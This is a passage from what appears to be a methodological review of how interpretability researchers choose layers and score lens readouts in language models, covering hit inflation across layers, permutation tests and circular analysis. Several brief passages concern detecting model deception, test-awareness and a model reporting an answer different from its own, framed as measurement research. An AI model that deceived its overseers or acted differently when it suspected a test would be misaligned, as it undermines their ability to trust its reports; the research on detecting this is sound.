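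Some of the difference may come from how Gong and colleagues weighed the evidence. Excess kurtosis, which Gurnee and colleagues used to mark the start of their band, was misleading in two of the smaller models. It spikes in the earliest layers of Llama-3.1-8B and starts high in Gemma-3-12B, and Gong and colleagues think this can reflect the current token or the uneven geometry of the lens directions. They therefore treated kurtosis only as supporting evidence. In both Qwen models, the kurtosis curve rises and falls several times, and they followed the longer trends in the other measures.

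These are reasonable judgments, but another researcher could look at the same plots and start the band elsewhere. In *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper*, Nanda (2026) repeated the CKA analysis on Qwen3.6-27B with a lens computed from only 25 prompts. He found a less tidy pattern than in Sonnet 4.5, with four or five blocks, two or three of them overlapping in the middle. He accepts the original paper's main claims but suspects that some finer details may not generalize between models. The start of the band looks like one of those details.

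Gong and colleagues also plot how often a concept's first token reaches the top ten at each layer they recorded, including layers outside the band. If they have no measurement for an early layer, they leave a gap in the curve instead of entering a zero. The plot lets readers see whether the band cuts off part of the signal, which they couldn't tell from a single score for the whole band.

### What a fixed choice can miss

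A study whose band begins at 38% of depth can't find anything that appears only in the first third of the model, as "Italy" does at "Verona" with the R-lens. The error is hard to notice afterwards because the study has no readouts from the excluded layers. A band that starts too late is most likely to miss concepts that the model looks up as soon as it reads a name, and one that ends too early is most likely to miss the last steps of a calculation.

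A wide band lowers the risk of missing the concept, but averaging over it dilutes the signal, as it did for concept B in the invented table. Suppose a concept raises the score by s at m of the n layers in a band and has no effect at the others. Suppose also that the score at each layer varies randomly with standard deviation σ, independently of the other layers. Averaging reduces the signal to ms/n and the random variation to σ/√n, so the ratio between them is

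`(m / √n) × (s / σ)`

A single layer that carries the concept has a ratio of s/σ, so the average is better only if m is greater than √n. The concept would have to be present in at least six of the 35 layers that Donnelly and colleagues averaged. In practice it would need to be in more, because neighboring layers share most of their residual stream and therefore much of their random variation, so averaging removes less of it. The average can still be the safer choice for someone who doesn't know where the concept is, since a single layer fixed in advance may not carry it.

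A band can also favor one tool over another. Gurnee and colleagues compared the J-lens and the logit lens layer by layer in Sonnet 4.5. Between about 38% and 58% of depth, the J-lens begins to recover unspoken intermediate steps and the logit lens mostly does not. From about 62% onwards, the logit lens shows useful steps too, and the two increasingly agree. Six of the 14 sampled layers in the band fall in the first range, where the J-lens has the advantage. Averaging over the whole band would therefore show a larger gap between the lenses than averaging over its upper half, and reading only layer 50 would favor the J-lens most.

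The same concern applies when Gong and colleagues compare the J-lens with the R-lens inside bands that they derived from the J-lens. Using the R-lens raised the share of prompts for which their method placed the right concept in the top ten by 15 to 24 percentage points, depending on the model. Four of the bands start early, where the R-lens is known to be stronger, which could explain some of the gain but probably not all of it. In Llama-3.3-70B, whose band leaves out the first two-fifths of the model, the gain was still 15 points.

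### When a fixed layer was not fixed

A paper can describe its layer as fixed in advance even though earlier results shaped the choice, usually without any intent to mislead. For example, a researcher tries a few prompts to see if the code works, notices that the concept is clearest around layer 40, and writes "we use layer 40" in the methods section. If those prompts are also in the final dataset, the choice favors the result in the same way as openly searching for the best layer.

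If the final prompts are new, the score at layer 40 is a fair estimate of how that layer performs. Comparisons between concepts can still be unfair. If the researcher picked layer 40 while looking at concept A, then A is read near its best depth, while concept B is read at a depth chosen for A. The result would support a claim about layer 40, but not that the model represents A more strongly than B.

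This problem affects the studies above to different degrees. Donnelly and colleagues largely avoid it for the J-lens because they took their band from a paper about a different model. Gurnee and colleagues are more exposed because they derived their band from Sonnet 4.5 and then used it in experiments on the same model. They based the band on measurements from general text that involved no target concepts, which limits the harm. But they chose the upper end partly by judgment after the fact, and that choice determines whether the last few layers, where the output dominates, count towards a result.

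Gong and colleagues set the bands for their main results before looking at the task. For several control experiments, they chose single layers based on preliminary readouts at each layer, then kept those layers the same within each comparison. Because they disclose this, readers can tell that the bands behind the main scores were not chosen based on the task, and that the controls show how the method behaves at layers already known to give usable readouts.

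For most papers, readers have only the researchers' word on whether they chose the layers before seeing the results. Researchers can provide a dated record by registering their choice. Before running the main experiment, they deposit a publicly timestamped document that states which layers they will read, as Ni and Zou did for the band in *Silent Dissent*. Anyone can then compare the document with the published method. If the researchers later have a good reason to change the band, they can report both results, and readers will know which one came from the original plan.

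To be useful, the document has to fix every choice that could change the score. It should name the model and the lens, give the first and last layer by number, and state whether the score is the average, the median or the best layer's result in the band. Percentages alone are not enough, because 92% of depth is layer 58 if the lens covers 63 layers and layer 59 if the researcher counts all 64. The document should also list any pilot prompts the researchers had already run and what they saw. Without that list, they could register a layer they had already chosen for its pilot results, and readers would have no way to tell.

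Registration shows when the researchers chose the band, but they may still have chosen a poor one. Two careful groups can register different layers of the same model. For Qwen3.6-27B, Gong and colleagues use layers 8 to 59, while another study, discussed later with the comparisons that reverse, registered much narrower bands. The best protection against an unlucky choice is to publish the curve for all layers next to the registered score, so readers can see how much the result would have changed if the band had started or ended elsewhere.

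## Counting the best layer in a band

After choosing a band of layers, a researcher has to combine a dozen or more readouts per prompt into one score. A best-over-band readout counts a hit at any layer in the band, which suits concepts that appear at different depths on different prompts. But a high hit rate means little without knowing how often an unrelated word hits in the same search.

### How hits accumulate

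If a token has probability p of reaching the top k in one readout, it misses with probability 1 − p. It misses in all of m independent readouts with probability (1 − p)^m, so

`P(at least one hit) = 1 − (1 − p)^m`

The formula applies equally to real detections and chance hits. Suppose a target is in the top k in 30% of readouts and an unrelated control concept in 5%:

| Readouts searched | Target hits | Control hits | Gap |
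|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30 | 0.05 | 0.25 |
| 6 | 0.88 | 0.26 | 0.62 |
| 14 | 0.99 | 0.51 | 0.48 |
| 50 | 1.00 | 0.92 | 0.08 |

Searching more readouts at first widens the gap between the target's hit rate and the control's, and the gap is largest at six readouts. After that, the target's rate can barely rise, while the control's keeps increasing. At 50 readouts, both hit on nearly every prompt, so the score barely separates them.

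Fifty readouts is not many. The band that Gurnee and colleagues use for Claude Sonnet 4.5 contains 14 of their sampled layers, so a search over that band and 50 token positions covers 700. To see what so large a search does by itself, imagine that the lens ranks the vocabulary at random, so that p is k divided by the vocabulary size V. The best rank is easy to estimate too. On average, m random draws divide the list of ranks into m + 1 equal stretches, and the best draw falls at the end of the first one:

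`expected best rank ≈ (V + 1) / (m + 1)`

The next table uses a vocabulary of 128,256 tokens, the smallest among the four models in *Silent Dissent*.

| Search | Token enters a top-10 list | Token enters a top-100 list | Expected best rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 layer, 1 position | 0.008% | 0.08% | about 64,000 |
| 14 layers, 1 position | 0.11% | 1.1% | about 8,550 |
| 14 layers, 50 positions | 5% | 42% | about 180 |

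A top-10 list is still a fairly strict test after 700 readouts, but a top-100 list isn't, since a random token would enter one on four prompts out of ten. The last column is for studies that report ranks instead of hits. Random ranks would produce an average best rank of 8,550 over 14 layers, which is much better than the midpoint of the vocabulary.

### Layers that repeat each other

Neighboring layers are not independent, so a word that ranks high by chance at one layer will often rank high at the next. If a chance hit at one layer always came with hits at the other 13, the chance rate for searching all 14 would be p, the same as for a single layer. If hits were independent across layers, the rate would be 1 − (1 − p)^14. Chance hits normally tend to occur together across layers, so the true rate normally lies between these two values.

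(It can be slightly higher if hits at different layers avoid each other. The control in the invented table behaved this way, which is why it reached 0.20 over four layers when the formula gives 0.19. The absolute limit is m times p.)

The same reasoning applies to any search over several candidates. *ByteMark* (2026) describes a detector for watermarks in generated text that has to try several tokenizers because it doesn't know which one produced the text. The search doesn't raise the false-alarm rate if all the tokenizers give false alarms on the same texts, and raises it the most if their false alarms are independent. With six tokenizers, the measured rate was close to the rate expected under independence. False alarms from layers of one model should overlap more than that, but how much more depends on the model and the lens, so the researcher has to measure it.

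We can use control concepts to measure how much counting the best layer in a band raises the rate of chance hits. Suppose a control hits in 2% of readouts at single layers, and on 10% of prompts when a hit at any layer in a 14-layer band counts. The band then produces about as many chance hits as five independent layers would. Fourteen independent layers would produce them on about 25% of prompts.

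### Why random ranks are too kind a comparison

Some words rank high in readouts of all kinds, and others rank high because they belong to the topic of the prompt. Both effects raise the chance rate well above the figures for random ranks.

Ni and Zou use a cutoff of 100 tokens, which is between 0.04% and 0.08% of the vocabulary, depending on the model. On the data they used to set up the test for Qwen3.5-4B, the control entity was in the top 100 at a single layer between 2% and 5% of the time, at least 25 times the random rate. Part of the excess comes from their scoring, which takes the best rank among the words in an entity's name, but a name would need at least 25 words to account for all of it. At 2% to 5% per layer, 14 independent layers would give chance hits on 25% to 51% of prompts, compared with 1.1% if ranks were random.

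Their control was also demanding because it came from the same category as the target, so a prompt about one country had another country as its control. A model that is working out a fact about Spain may well have other countries fairly high in its readouts. Gurnee and colleagues show that a readout can include a wide range of related words. After the model had read only the word "shark" at the start of a list, the J-lens already showed "whale", "fish", "swimming", "submarine" and "ocean". A researcher who had predicted "ocean" at that position would have scored a hit, although nothing in the task required it.

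Frequent words cause trouble even when they have no link to the topic. With the template lens, a variant of the J-lens for words of several tokens, Gurnee and colleagues found a small set of words near the top of the readouts on many transcripts where they seemed irrelevant. They removed these words from the vocabulary, which they describe as effective but not principled. In *Gathered, Not Admitted*, Mazaheri (2026) instead compares the target's J-lens log-probability with that of control tokens that are about equally common. This seems better for a best-over-band score, since a common word whose rank varies between layers has many chances to be near the top in at least one of them.

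A chance hit in this sense may still be meaningful. One prompt asked Sonnet 4.5 whether it could detect an implanted thought. Nobody had implanted one, but "elephant" appeared near the top of the J-lens readout at one comma. When the researchers started the model's answer with a claim to have detected a thought, its most likely next word was also "elephant". The word was part of what the model was disposed to report, but researchers studying another concept would have to treat it as noise.

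### Every accepted synonym is another chance

A strict match misses a concept that the model expresses in another word or another language, so researchers often accept any word from a list. Each word added to the list makes a match by chance more likely. If ranks were random, the search over 700 top-10 lists would find a single given word 5% of the time, at least one of five words 24% of the time, and at least one of fifty words 93% of the time.

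*Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) looks for signs that Qwen3-8B registers a statement as false, using a list of 50 words. Fifteen are English, from "untrue" to "confusing", and 35 are Chinese. The study counts how many of the top ten tokens are on the list at every generated token and layer, then averages over the response and the facts. Its headline figure is the mean over layers 16 to 28. If a response had counted as a hit whenever any listed word appeared in any top-10 list, almost every response would have counted.

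Averaging stops the chances from accumulating, but the list still has a background level above zero, so only differences between models or conditions are informative. The Chinese words also came from the model's own reasoning, and words a model already uses are likely to appear more often in its readouts than words from a dictionary. A matched control list would have to come from the same reasoning.

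How much a longer list increases accidental matches has to be measured, as an example from ordinary text matching shows. *LABEL* (2026), a study of what reference texts and language models contain about drugs, checks whether a drug's Wikipedia text names a disease that the drug treats off-label, and runs the same check on three unrelated diseases for each real one. With exact names only, the real diseases matched 10.5% of the time and the unrelated ones 0.72%. When the researchers also accepted alternative names and the names of disease families, the rates rose to 23.67% and 3.28%. Real matches more than doubled, but the ratio of real to accidental matches fell from about 15 to about 7.

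Ni and Zou also accept several words for one entity, so either "Sagrada" or "Familia" counts for "Sagrada Familia". They apply the same rule to the control. If the target had four accepted words and the control only one, the target would have looked better than it was. They drop any token that two entities in the same item share.

### The copying experiment

The sum that Sonnet 4.5 evaluated while copying a sentence about a painting comes from a larger experiment, in which Gurnee and colleagues tested whether a model can hold a concept in mind when told to. In another example, they told the model to concentrate on citrus fruits, and "orange" topped the J-lens readout over a range of layers.

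The larger experiment has three tasks. In two of them the model copies text while thinking of a member of a category or evaluating a mathematical expression. In the third it silently counts the characters per line of a passage that it reads. For the first two, a trial counts as positive if the target is the top-ranked token at any layer and any position in the copied text. The researchers compared three conditions:

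- a positive instruction, such as to concentrate on X while writing
- an instruction to ignore X, for instance because it is irrelevant to the task
- no instruction about X.

With the positive instruction, the target appeared on a substantial share of trials, and that share tended to rise with model size. With the instruction to ignore it, the target appeared much less often, but still sometimes. Without an instruction, the rate was about zero.

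The size of the search can't explain the hits, because the trials without an instruction gave the target just as many chances to appear and their hit rate was near zero. That rate comes from real readouts, so it also accounts for what random ranks leave out, such as common words and overlap between layers.

Counting only first place also helps, because a random token would rank first in at least one of 700 readouts about 0.5% of the time, compared with 42% for the top 100. If the same experiment had counted the top 100, the baseline might have been too high for the result to show much.

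The line-counting task needed a different score. On a line of 40 characters, the readouts contained "forty" but also 39, 41, 43, "fifty" and "thirty". With so many different numbers, the correct one might well have appeared somewhere. Gurnee and colleagues looked at all the readouts with a number in first place and reported the fraction of those numbers that matched the true width. Unlike a best-over-band score, this score goes down when wrong numbers appear.

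The baseline prompt has no instruction and doesn't contain the target word, so comparing against it can't show whether an instruction to think about the word has an effect beyond mentioning it. An appendix to the paper adds a condition that merely mentions the concept, with five to eight phrasings for each condition. On the category and mathematics tasks, the target ranked first at some layer in the band on most trials after a mention alone, and the instruction to focus raised that rate only slightly. Telling the model not to think about the target produced about the same rate as mentioning it.

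Mazaheri found a similar effect of printed words in a different experiment. The prompts in every condition included the same table of labels, so the correct label never appeared in some prompts but not others. Deliberately letting the prompts differ in this way inflated the main effect by 26%.

The evidence that instructions control the readouts therefore comes mainly from the instruction to ignore the concept. That instruction also named the target, but in every model the target appeared much less often than when the prompt simply mentioned it. The small difference between focusing and mentioning is harder to interpret, because a trial with one hit counts the same as a trial with a hundred. If a mention already produces one hit on most trials, the score can barely rise even if an instruction keeps the concept in the readouts for longer. The share of layers and positions with a hit would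 have been a better measure for that comparison.

### Testing a maximum against other maxima

Gurnee and colleagues could remove the instruction and run the prompt again. Many studies have no such condition. For a question whose unspoken intermediate step is "Spain", there is no version of the prompt that is identical except that Spain is irrelevant. The substitute is to search the same readouts for concepts that belong to other prompts:

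1. Fix the search, including the layers, the positions, k and the accepted tokens for each concept.
2. Record whether each prompt's own concept hits. The share of prompts with a hit is the observed score.
3. Run exactly the same search on each prompt for the other prompts' concepts, and report how often they hit.
4. Shuffle the concepts among the prompts and compute the share of prompts with a hit again. Repeat this 1,000 times.
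5. Count the shuffles that score at least as high as the real pairing. If there are b of them, the p-value is `(1 + b) / 1001`.

The model processes each prompt only once, because a readout ranks every token in the vocabulary and the researcher can look up any concept afterwards. With 100 prompts and a different concept for each, there are 100 real pairs and 9,900 mismatched ones. Suppose the correct concept appears somewhere in the band for 30 prompts, and when the concepts are shuffled across prompts, the assigned concept appears for 20 on average. If 11 of 1,000 shuffles reach 30 or more, the p-value is 12/1001, or about 0.012.

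*LAYERSCOPE* (2026) uses the same kind of shuffle to compare layers of video and text models. The shuffle changes which text is paired with which video and leaves both sets of representations unchanged. This method is suitable here because it changes only the pairing that the hypothesis is about, while word frequencies and the overlap between layers stay the same.

The procedure is a form of the max-statistic permutation test, which comes from brain imaging. A brain scan consists of thousands of small volumes called voxels, and researchers test each one for an effect. With 1,000 voxels and a 5% error rate per test, about 50 will look significant even if there is no effect in any of them. *Nonparametric permutation tests for functional neuroimaging* (Nichols and Holmes, 2002) gives practical instructions for correcting this by permutation. The researcher shuffles the labels of the scans, computes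 the statistic at every voxel, keeps only the largest value, and repeats. A voxel in the real data counts as significant if its statistic exceeds 95% of these maxima.

The maximum is the right value to keep because a false positive occurs somewhere in the image exactly when the largest value passes the threshold. Brainder's *Why the maximum statistic?* (2017) gives the chance of that as 1 − F(t)^V for V independent voxels, where F(t) is the probability that one voxel stays at or below the threshold t. This is the formula for multiple readouts again, with 1 − F(t) in place of p. When the maxima come from permutations, the voxels don't have to be independent. *Connectivity-based fixel enhancement*, a paper on a method for analyzing diffusion scans, adds that each permutation has to move complete images, which preserves the dependence between their parts. For a language model, a prompt's readouts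 from all layers therefore have to stay together in each permutation.

An any-layer score takes the maximum over layers separately for each prompt. If the researcher instead picks the layer with the highest hit rate over the whole prompt set, they also have to pick the best layer separately for each shuffle, and it will often be a different one. Testing the shuffles only at the layer that was best on the real data would leave the search out of the comparison.

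There is good evidence that permutation tests work on correlated data. *Controlling the familywise error rate in widefield optical neuroimaging of functional connectivity* repeatedly divided normal mice into two arbitrary groups, so any difference detected was a false positive. Permutation tests always kept the error rate to the intended 5%, while one common method that relies on a formula for the maximum reached 62%.

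Robbani (2026), in *Readable, Faithful, Used*, applied the test to Mistral-7B, to find out whether the model arranges demographic groups in the way their survey answers differ. The candidates were 1,024 attention heads, the parallel units that make up the attention component of each layer. After the group labels were out of order, the best head still reached correlations that look respectable. The value that only 5% of shuffles exceeded was between 0.34 and 0.46, depending on which attributes defined the groups. The real maxima, from 0.45 to 0.74, passed the test in all six cases. But a correlation of 0.4 from the best of 1,024 heads could easily have been noise. (The maximum is also too high as an estimate of the effect, a problem covered in the discussion of trained probes.)

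### What to shuffle with what

Shuffling across categories makes the test too easy to pass. If half the prompts are about animals and half about countries, the shuffle will often pair a question about spiders with the target "France". The real pairs will then score higher than the shuffled ones even if the readouts show only that a prompt is about some country. Shuffling within categories removes this advantage. Ni and Zou do this by drawing each control from the target's own category.

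Shuffling also fails if every prompt has the same target, because every shuffle reproduces the original data. A researcher who looks for "fake" in 100 test scenarios needs to also search for matched words in the same scenarios, or to add comparable scenarios in which the model has no reason to suspect a test. In the second design, the researcher shuffles the labels that mark which scenarios are tests.

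Prompts that share a concept provide less evidence than the same number of independent prompts. In their main test on Qwen3.5-4B, Ni and Zou had 54 records but only 18 different intermediate entities. When they accounted for this, the lower end of the 95% interval for their main result fell from 0.78 to 0.67. Robbani's 240 test items came from 12 pairs of groups, so Robbani permuted whole pairs instead of single items.

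Even a good shuffle can't distinguish a concept the model uses from one that is merely associated with the prompt. If the prompt mentions a shark, "ocean" would beat most words from other prompts whether or not the model used it. To help tell them apart, a researcher can add controls that are as closely associated with the prompt as the target is but play no part in the answer. For a question about the capital of the country where the Sagrada Familia is, "Gaudí" would be a harder control than "Norway". If "Spain" doesn't beat "Gaudí", the readouts are no evidence that the model worked out the intermediate step.

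### When the best layer is the right thing to count

A best-over-band readout is a good choice for screening, when someone wants to know if a concept is present anywhere and will check each hit afterwards. Suppose an auditor has 1,000 transcripts, ten of which contain signs of deception. A search finds nine of the ten and also flags 20% of the others, so the auditor has 207 transcripts to read instead of 1,000. However, the share flagged, about 21%, would be a badly misleading estimate of how common deception is, since the true figure is 1%.

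Counting the best layer is also the right way to score a claim that a concept is absent. A miss at one layer is weak evidence, as Ni and Zou learned from an early version of their study. They had a coordinator tell the model which multiple-choice letter to report, whatever its own answer was. At a layer they had fixed in advance, the model's own letter ranked first in none of 1,000 cases, although they knew that its own answer differed from the one it gave. They concluded that the readout could not detect the difference and changed what they looked for. Finding nothing across the whole band is stronger evidence, provided the same search finds the concept on prompts where the researcher knows it is present.

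The score is a poor choice for comparing texts of different lengths. Under random ranks, a given token enters at least one top-10 list across 14 layers in 5% of 50-token responses and 42% of 500-token responses. If a model writes longer answers when it suspects a test, words about testing will appear in the top-10 lists for more of those answers simply because the answers are longer, and so will unrelated words. The same problem arises when comparing models with different numbers of layers in the band. A researcher can cut the texts to the same length and sample the same number of layers from each model, or report the share of readouts with a hit, which doesn't automatically rise with the number of readouts.

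## Choosing the layer by what its readout says

A researcher with 25 ranked lists for one token position, one per layer, will be tempted to report the list that makes sense. That list may come from the layer where the expected word ranks first, the first layer where any recognizable words appear, or a layer where a new lens finds a word that an older lens misses. A readout chosen this way looks like a single measurement unless the paper describes the search behind it.

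### Ten legible layers

*The Latin Substrate* (Gurgurov, Saji and colleagues, 2026) openly describes how it chose its layer. The paper studies how models handle languages written in more than one script, such as Hindi, which appears in both Devanagari and Latin letters. One question is whether a model converting a word between two non-Latin scripts spells it in Latin letters on the way. In the opening example, Llama-2-13B, an open model with 40 layers, converts the Malayalam word for "tiger" into Devanagari. The logit lens shows the pieces "ka", "adu" and "va" from about layer 20 upwards, until the Devanagari characters replace them.

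They then measure how often this happens with a score for each layer, the latent fraction:

`latent fraction(l) = share of generated tokens for which a romanized piece has probability > 0.1 at layer l`

They averaged this over about 130 Malayalam words for each of five target scripts, and did the same with Greek words. In all five models tested, romanized pieces appeared at more than trivial rates in the upper layers, whatever the target script.

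They computed the score only for the last ten layers of each model, for two reasons. First, the logit lens is unreliable in early layers, which would be a reason to avoid them whatever the target. Second, romanized pieces were legible in the last ten layers of the examples they had looked at. The second reason makes this a content-selected readout, with the same window used for every prompt.

The ten-layer window is enough to support the claim that romanized pieces appear in the upper layers. It also allows comparisons between target scripts within a model, since the same layers are read for every script. The threshold is fairly strict, because at most nine tokens can have a probability above 0.1 at once. But some romanized pieces are only two letters long and could pass by chance. Counting how often pieces of unrelated words pass would show how common this is.

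Because the window covers only the last ten layers, it can't show where romanization begins or whether it is concentrated near the end of the network. In the "tiger" example, about half of the layers with romanized pieces come before the last ten. Ten layers are 31% of the depth of Llama-3.1-8B but only 12.5% of Llama-3.1-70B, so the two models' curves cover different fractions of their depth. The score also counts only romanized pieces, so it doesn't show whether Latin script appears more often than some third script would.

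Gurgurov and colleagues call their result a "decodability signal rather than direct causal evidence". Their causal claims rest on other experiments that don't use the window. In one, they searched every layer of Llama-3.1-8B for attention heads that affect which script the model writes in. One of the five most important heads was in layer 20 of 32, so a search limited to the ten legible layers would have missed it.

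### Circular analysis

If researchers use the target to help choose the layer, finding it there is not independent evidence that the model represents it. The best-known version of this argument comes from neuroscience. *Circular analysis in systems neuroscience* (Kriegeskorte, Simmons and colleagues, 2009) examines what happens when researchers use the same measurements to choose where to look and to report what they find there, a practice the paper calls double dipping.

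The researchers used brain scans of people who looked at pictures of objects and judged either whether each object was animate or whether it was pleasant. They selected the voxels whose activity differed between any two conditions in the complete dataset, which included the runs later used for testing. They then learned each condition's activity pattern from the odd-numbered runs and used it to identify the condition in the even-numbered runs. Accuracy was above 90% for both the object's category and the task, where guessing would give 50%.

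Kriegeskorte and colleagues then replaced the brain scans with random numbers and got equivalent results. Because they had used the even-numbered runs to help choose the voxels, those runs were no longer a fair test. When they chose the voxels without using the test data, accuracy fell to chance for both the random numbers and the task. Accuracy for the category fell to about 75%, which was still significant, so the circular analysis had failed to distinguish a real effect from an absent one or from noise.

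A researcher who picks the layer where "Spain" is most visible, then reports how visible "Spain" is there, makes the same mistake. The distortion will usually be smaller, because a model has dozens of layers and a brain scan has around 100,000 voxels. Searching over positions and synonyms as well gives the researcher more options to choose from, which makes this difference smaller.

Circular analysis can distort a comparison even when the effect is real. In a simulation, Kriegeskorte and colleagues created a brain region that responded equally to conditions A and B and not at all to C or D. They located the region by looking for voxels that responded more to A than to D, correcting properly for multiple tests. In 20 of 100 simulations, the region then appeared to respond significantly more to A than to B. A valid test at the same significance level would find a difference in about five. Choosing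 a layer by looking at concept A biases a comparison between A and B toward A in the same way.

Of 134 brain-imaging papers that five leading journals published in 2008, 57 contained at least one such analysis, and another 20 gave too little information to tell. Kriegeskorte and colleagues did not conclude that all 57 were wrong, because a paper's main claim may not depend on the distorted result.

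Researchers who record electrical activity from the brain have to choose a time window, much as one chooses a layer in a language model. *Lessons from a catalogue of 6674 brain recordings* cites an early paper in which the researchers openly said they chose their windows after inspecting the recordings. More often, according to the same review, researchers alternate between preliminary plots and tests for months, until they lose track of which came first. Anyone who has spent weeks comparing layers in an interactive lens viewer is in a similar position.

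### One concept, one prompt or a whole set

If we search for the best layer for each concept, we need to do the same for the control, as in the invented table. Suppose a control hits by chance on 5% of prompts at each of 14 layers. Over 40 prompts, it averages two hits per layer, but about 4.6 hits, or 12%, at its best layer if the layers are independent. On 40 new prompts, that layer would average about two hits again. A target that scores 12% at its own best layer has therefore done no better than chance, even though 12% is more than double the control's 5% at a typical layer.

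Choosing a separate layer for each prompt is even more circular. If a figure shows ten prompts, each at a layer where the expected word ranks first, the word ranks first in all ten panels because of how the layers were chosen. The figure leaves out how many prompts had no such layer, which is the informative number.

A researcher may instead choose the layer whose list of words looks most meaningful, without searching for a particular word. This reduces the influence of the researcher's expectations but doesn't remove it, because someone who knows that a question is about spiders will find "web" and "legs" more meaningful than "been" and "not". A colleague who hasn't seen the prompts could make the choice instead.

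Choosing a single layer for a whole prompt set makes a good result less likely to be luck, because the layer has to suit many prompts at once. The larger the set, the less the choice of layer inflates the result. But adding more prompts of the same kind won't stop the layer from suiting one concept in the set better than another.

### Choosing on one set of prompts, scoring on another

The standard remedy is to choose the layer using one set of prompts and score it on another. With 100 prompts, a researcher can choose the layer using 50 and score it on the other 50, then swap the halves and average the scores. If the two chosen layers are far apart, there is no stable best layer, and the researcher should report this.

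The claim determines how the prompts used to choose the layer must differ from those used to score it. If a prompt is in both sets, the layer is scored on a prompt that helped choose it. Paraphrases are nearly as bad, since two wordings of one question probably share most of their quirks. A question about the capital of the country with the Sagrada Familia and one about that country's currency are different prompts, but both have "Spain" as the unspoken step. Putting one in each set can show that the layer works for "Spain" in a new question, but not that it works for unspoken steps in general. That broader claim requires every prompt about Spain to be in the same set, so that the layer is scored on concepts that weren't used to choose it.

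Sentence structure can also matter. If every prompt ends in "is", the chosen layer may suit that ending, so a fair test needs some prompts that end differently. The researcher also has to finalize the list of accepted synonyms before scoring, because adding words afterward can raise a poor score.

Gurgurov and colleagues ranked attention heads using 50 sentence pairs from one dataset and tested them on 70 prompts from another. Using separate datasets for selection and testing would also work for layers. For each prompt in romanized Hindi, they replaced the outputs of the top five heads with the same heads' outputs for that prompt in Devanagari. When they did this at every generated token, the model switched to Devanagari on all 70 prompts. Replacing the outputs of five random heads or the five lowest-ranked heads never produced a switch.

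They also took heads they had found with Hindi or Arabic and tested them in Russian, Marathi, Urdu, Greek and Japanese. The heads changed the script in most of these languages. Russian, Greek and Japanese are the harder test, because Marathi uses the same script as Hindi and Urdu's script is close to that of Arabic.

Kriegeskorte and colleagues say that researchers with too few prompts to split can use the same data to choose a layer and compute the score there, if the quantity used for choosing would be unrelated to the score when there is no real effect. Lens statistics that ignore the target, such as those used to fix a band, may qualify. But Kriegeskorte and colleagues warn that two quantities can seem unrelated in theory and still depend on each other in the data, so it is safer to also score control concepts at the chosen layer.

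### Readable lists with little in them

Some words reach the top of a readout whatever the prompt, so a list of ordinary words can look more meaningful than a list of fragments without being so. Gupta, Yeung and colleagues used the tuned lens to read four open models on Wikipedia passages in *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* (2026). At the first layer of one model, Pythia-6.9B, more than 75% of the top-ranked tokens were among the ten most frequent tokens in English Wikipedia, compared with only about a third of the model's final predictions. About 80% of these early top-ranked tokens had been replaced by the last layer.

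With the logit lens, the early layers instead showed mostly tokens from outside the thousand most frequent. Gupta and colleagues think the logit lens fails to decode these layers, and that rare tokens dominate because there are tens of thousands of them. A researcher who chose an early layer because its words looked familiar would therefore choose differently with each lens.

Gupta and colleagues argue that the common words reflect the model and not the tuned lens. An early layer has little information about the context, so a common word is the best guess. As evidence, they report that the average probability the tuned lens gives each token is close to the average in the model's final output. They also retrained the lens with the influence of "the" cut by a factor of 1,000, and "the" was still the second most common top-ranked token in the early layers.

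The first result is inconclusive because a lens that used no information from the prompt, but had learned to match the model's output, would produce much the same averages. In the comparison of lenses in Claude Sonnet 4.5, the tuned lens's early advantage came from an offset that is identical for every input. The retraining test is better evidence, though it covers only one token. Under either explanation, readers can learn very little about the prompt from a common word at the top of an early layer's list.

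The same pattern makes it risky to choose the first layer where a word appears. Gupta and colleagues recorded the first layer at which the model's final prediction ranked first. In two of the models, this was around layer 5 on average for determiners such as "the" and closer to layer 20 for nouns, verbs and adjectives. They conclude that easier words need fewer layers. But if "the" tops many early lists by default, it will seem to be predicted early whenever it is also the final prediction. They found a similar order when they recorded the last time a word entered the top ranks, which excludes guesses that disappear and come back. A default guess that matched the final prediction would still count as early, though, because it would never leave the top.

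One of a task's answer words can also be a default. When Pythia-6.9B classified the sentiment of movie reviews, "positive" ranked above "negative" on average until the last layer. A researcher who tested only favorable reviews and chose a layer where "positive" ranked first would credit the model with a judgment it might not yet have made. Adding unfavorable reviews would reveal the default.

In *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper*, Nanda raises a related problem with top-k lists. Some tokens' scores vary more than others, for instance because their row in the unembedding matrix is longer. These tokens reach the top of the list more often than tokens with the same average score that vary less. He suspects this might partly explain why English words are so prominent when a model works in another language.

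One way to reduce both effects is to compare each token with its own usual score at that layer:

`adjusted score = (score − token's mean on unrelated text) / token's standard deviation on unrelated text`

Once the scores are adjusted for how high each token usually scores, a comma can top the list only if its score is unusually high for a comma. This adjustment can change which lists look readable, so the researcher should make it before choosing the layer.

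### A failed replication on GPT-2

An independent researcher who tried to reproduce the J-lens on GPT-2 ran into several of these artifacts. The researcher compared the J-lens with the logit lens on 60 prompts, using versions of GPT-2 with 124 million and 355 million parameters. The measure was how highly each lens ranked the model's own next-token prediction. The logit lens did better at all 11 layers tested in the smaller model and at 22 of 23 in the larger one. It also did better at ranking the tokens up to five positions further on.

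This is weak evidence against the J-lens, because the J-lens isn't meant to be the better predictor of the next token, GPT-2 suits the logit lens, and the test didn't cover intermediate steps that the model doesn't output. The small amount of text used to compute the lens, at most 150 sequences, is a less convincing explanation for the result, because Nanda notes that ten prompts work almost as well as a thousand in the original paper's checks.

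In one attempt to improve the J-lens, the researcher kept only the largest 1% of the entries in its matrix and set the rest to zero. The J-lens then beat the logit lens at seven of the 11 layers in the smaller model. But only nine different tokens ranked first across all 60 prompts, and all of them were filler, such as commas and spaces. These tokens are common, so a lens that always puts them at the top can get a good average rank without extracting anything from the prompt.

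Keeping only the largest entries in the matrix left mostly those involving two of GPT-2's outlier dimensions, which are components of the residual stream with values far larger than the rest. Such a component can dominate any weighted sum it enters and push the same few tokens to the top at every position. The researcher discovered this only by reading the lists, because the change looked like an improvement from the scores alone.

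Both lenses also add a constant to each token's score, whatever the prompt, and in GPT-2 this constant correlated at 0.66 with the logarithm of the token's frequency. After the researcher removed it, the correct token's typical rank at the first layer worsened from 43 to 910 with the logit lens and from 2,759 to 40,992 with the J-lens, out of about 50,000 tokens. The logit lens still ranked the correct token higher, but much of its apparent early success had come from favoring common words.

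### When looking for the layer is the right method

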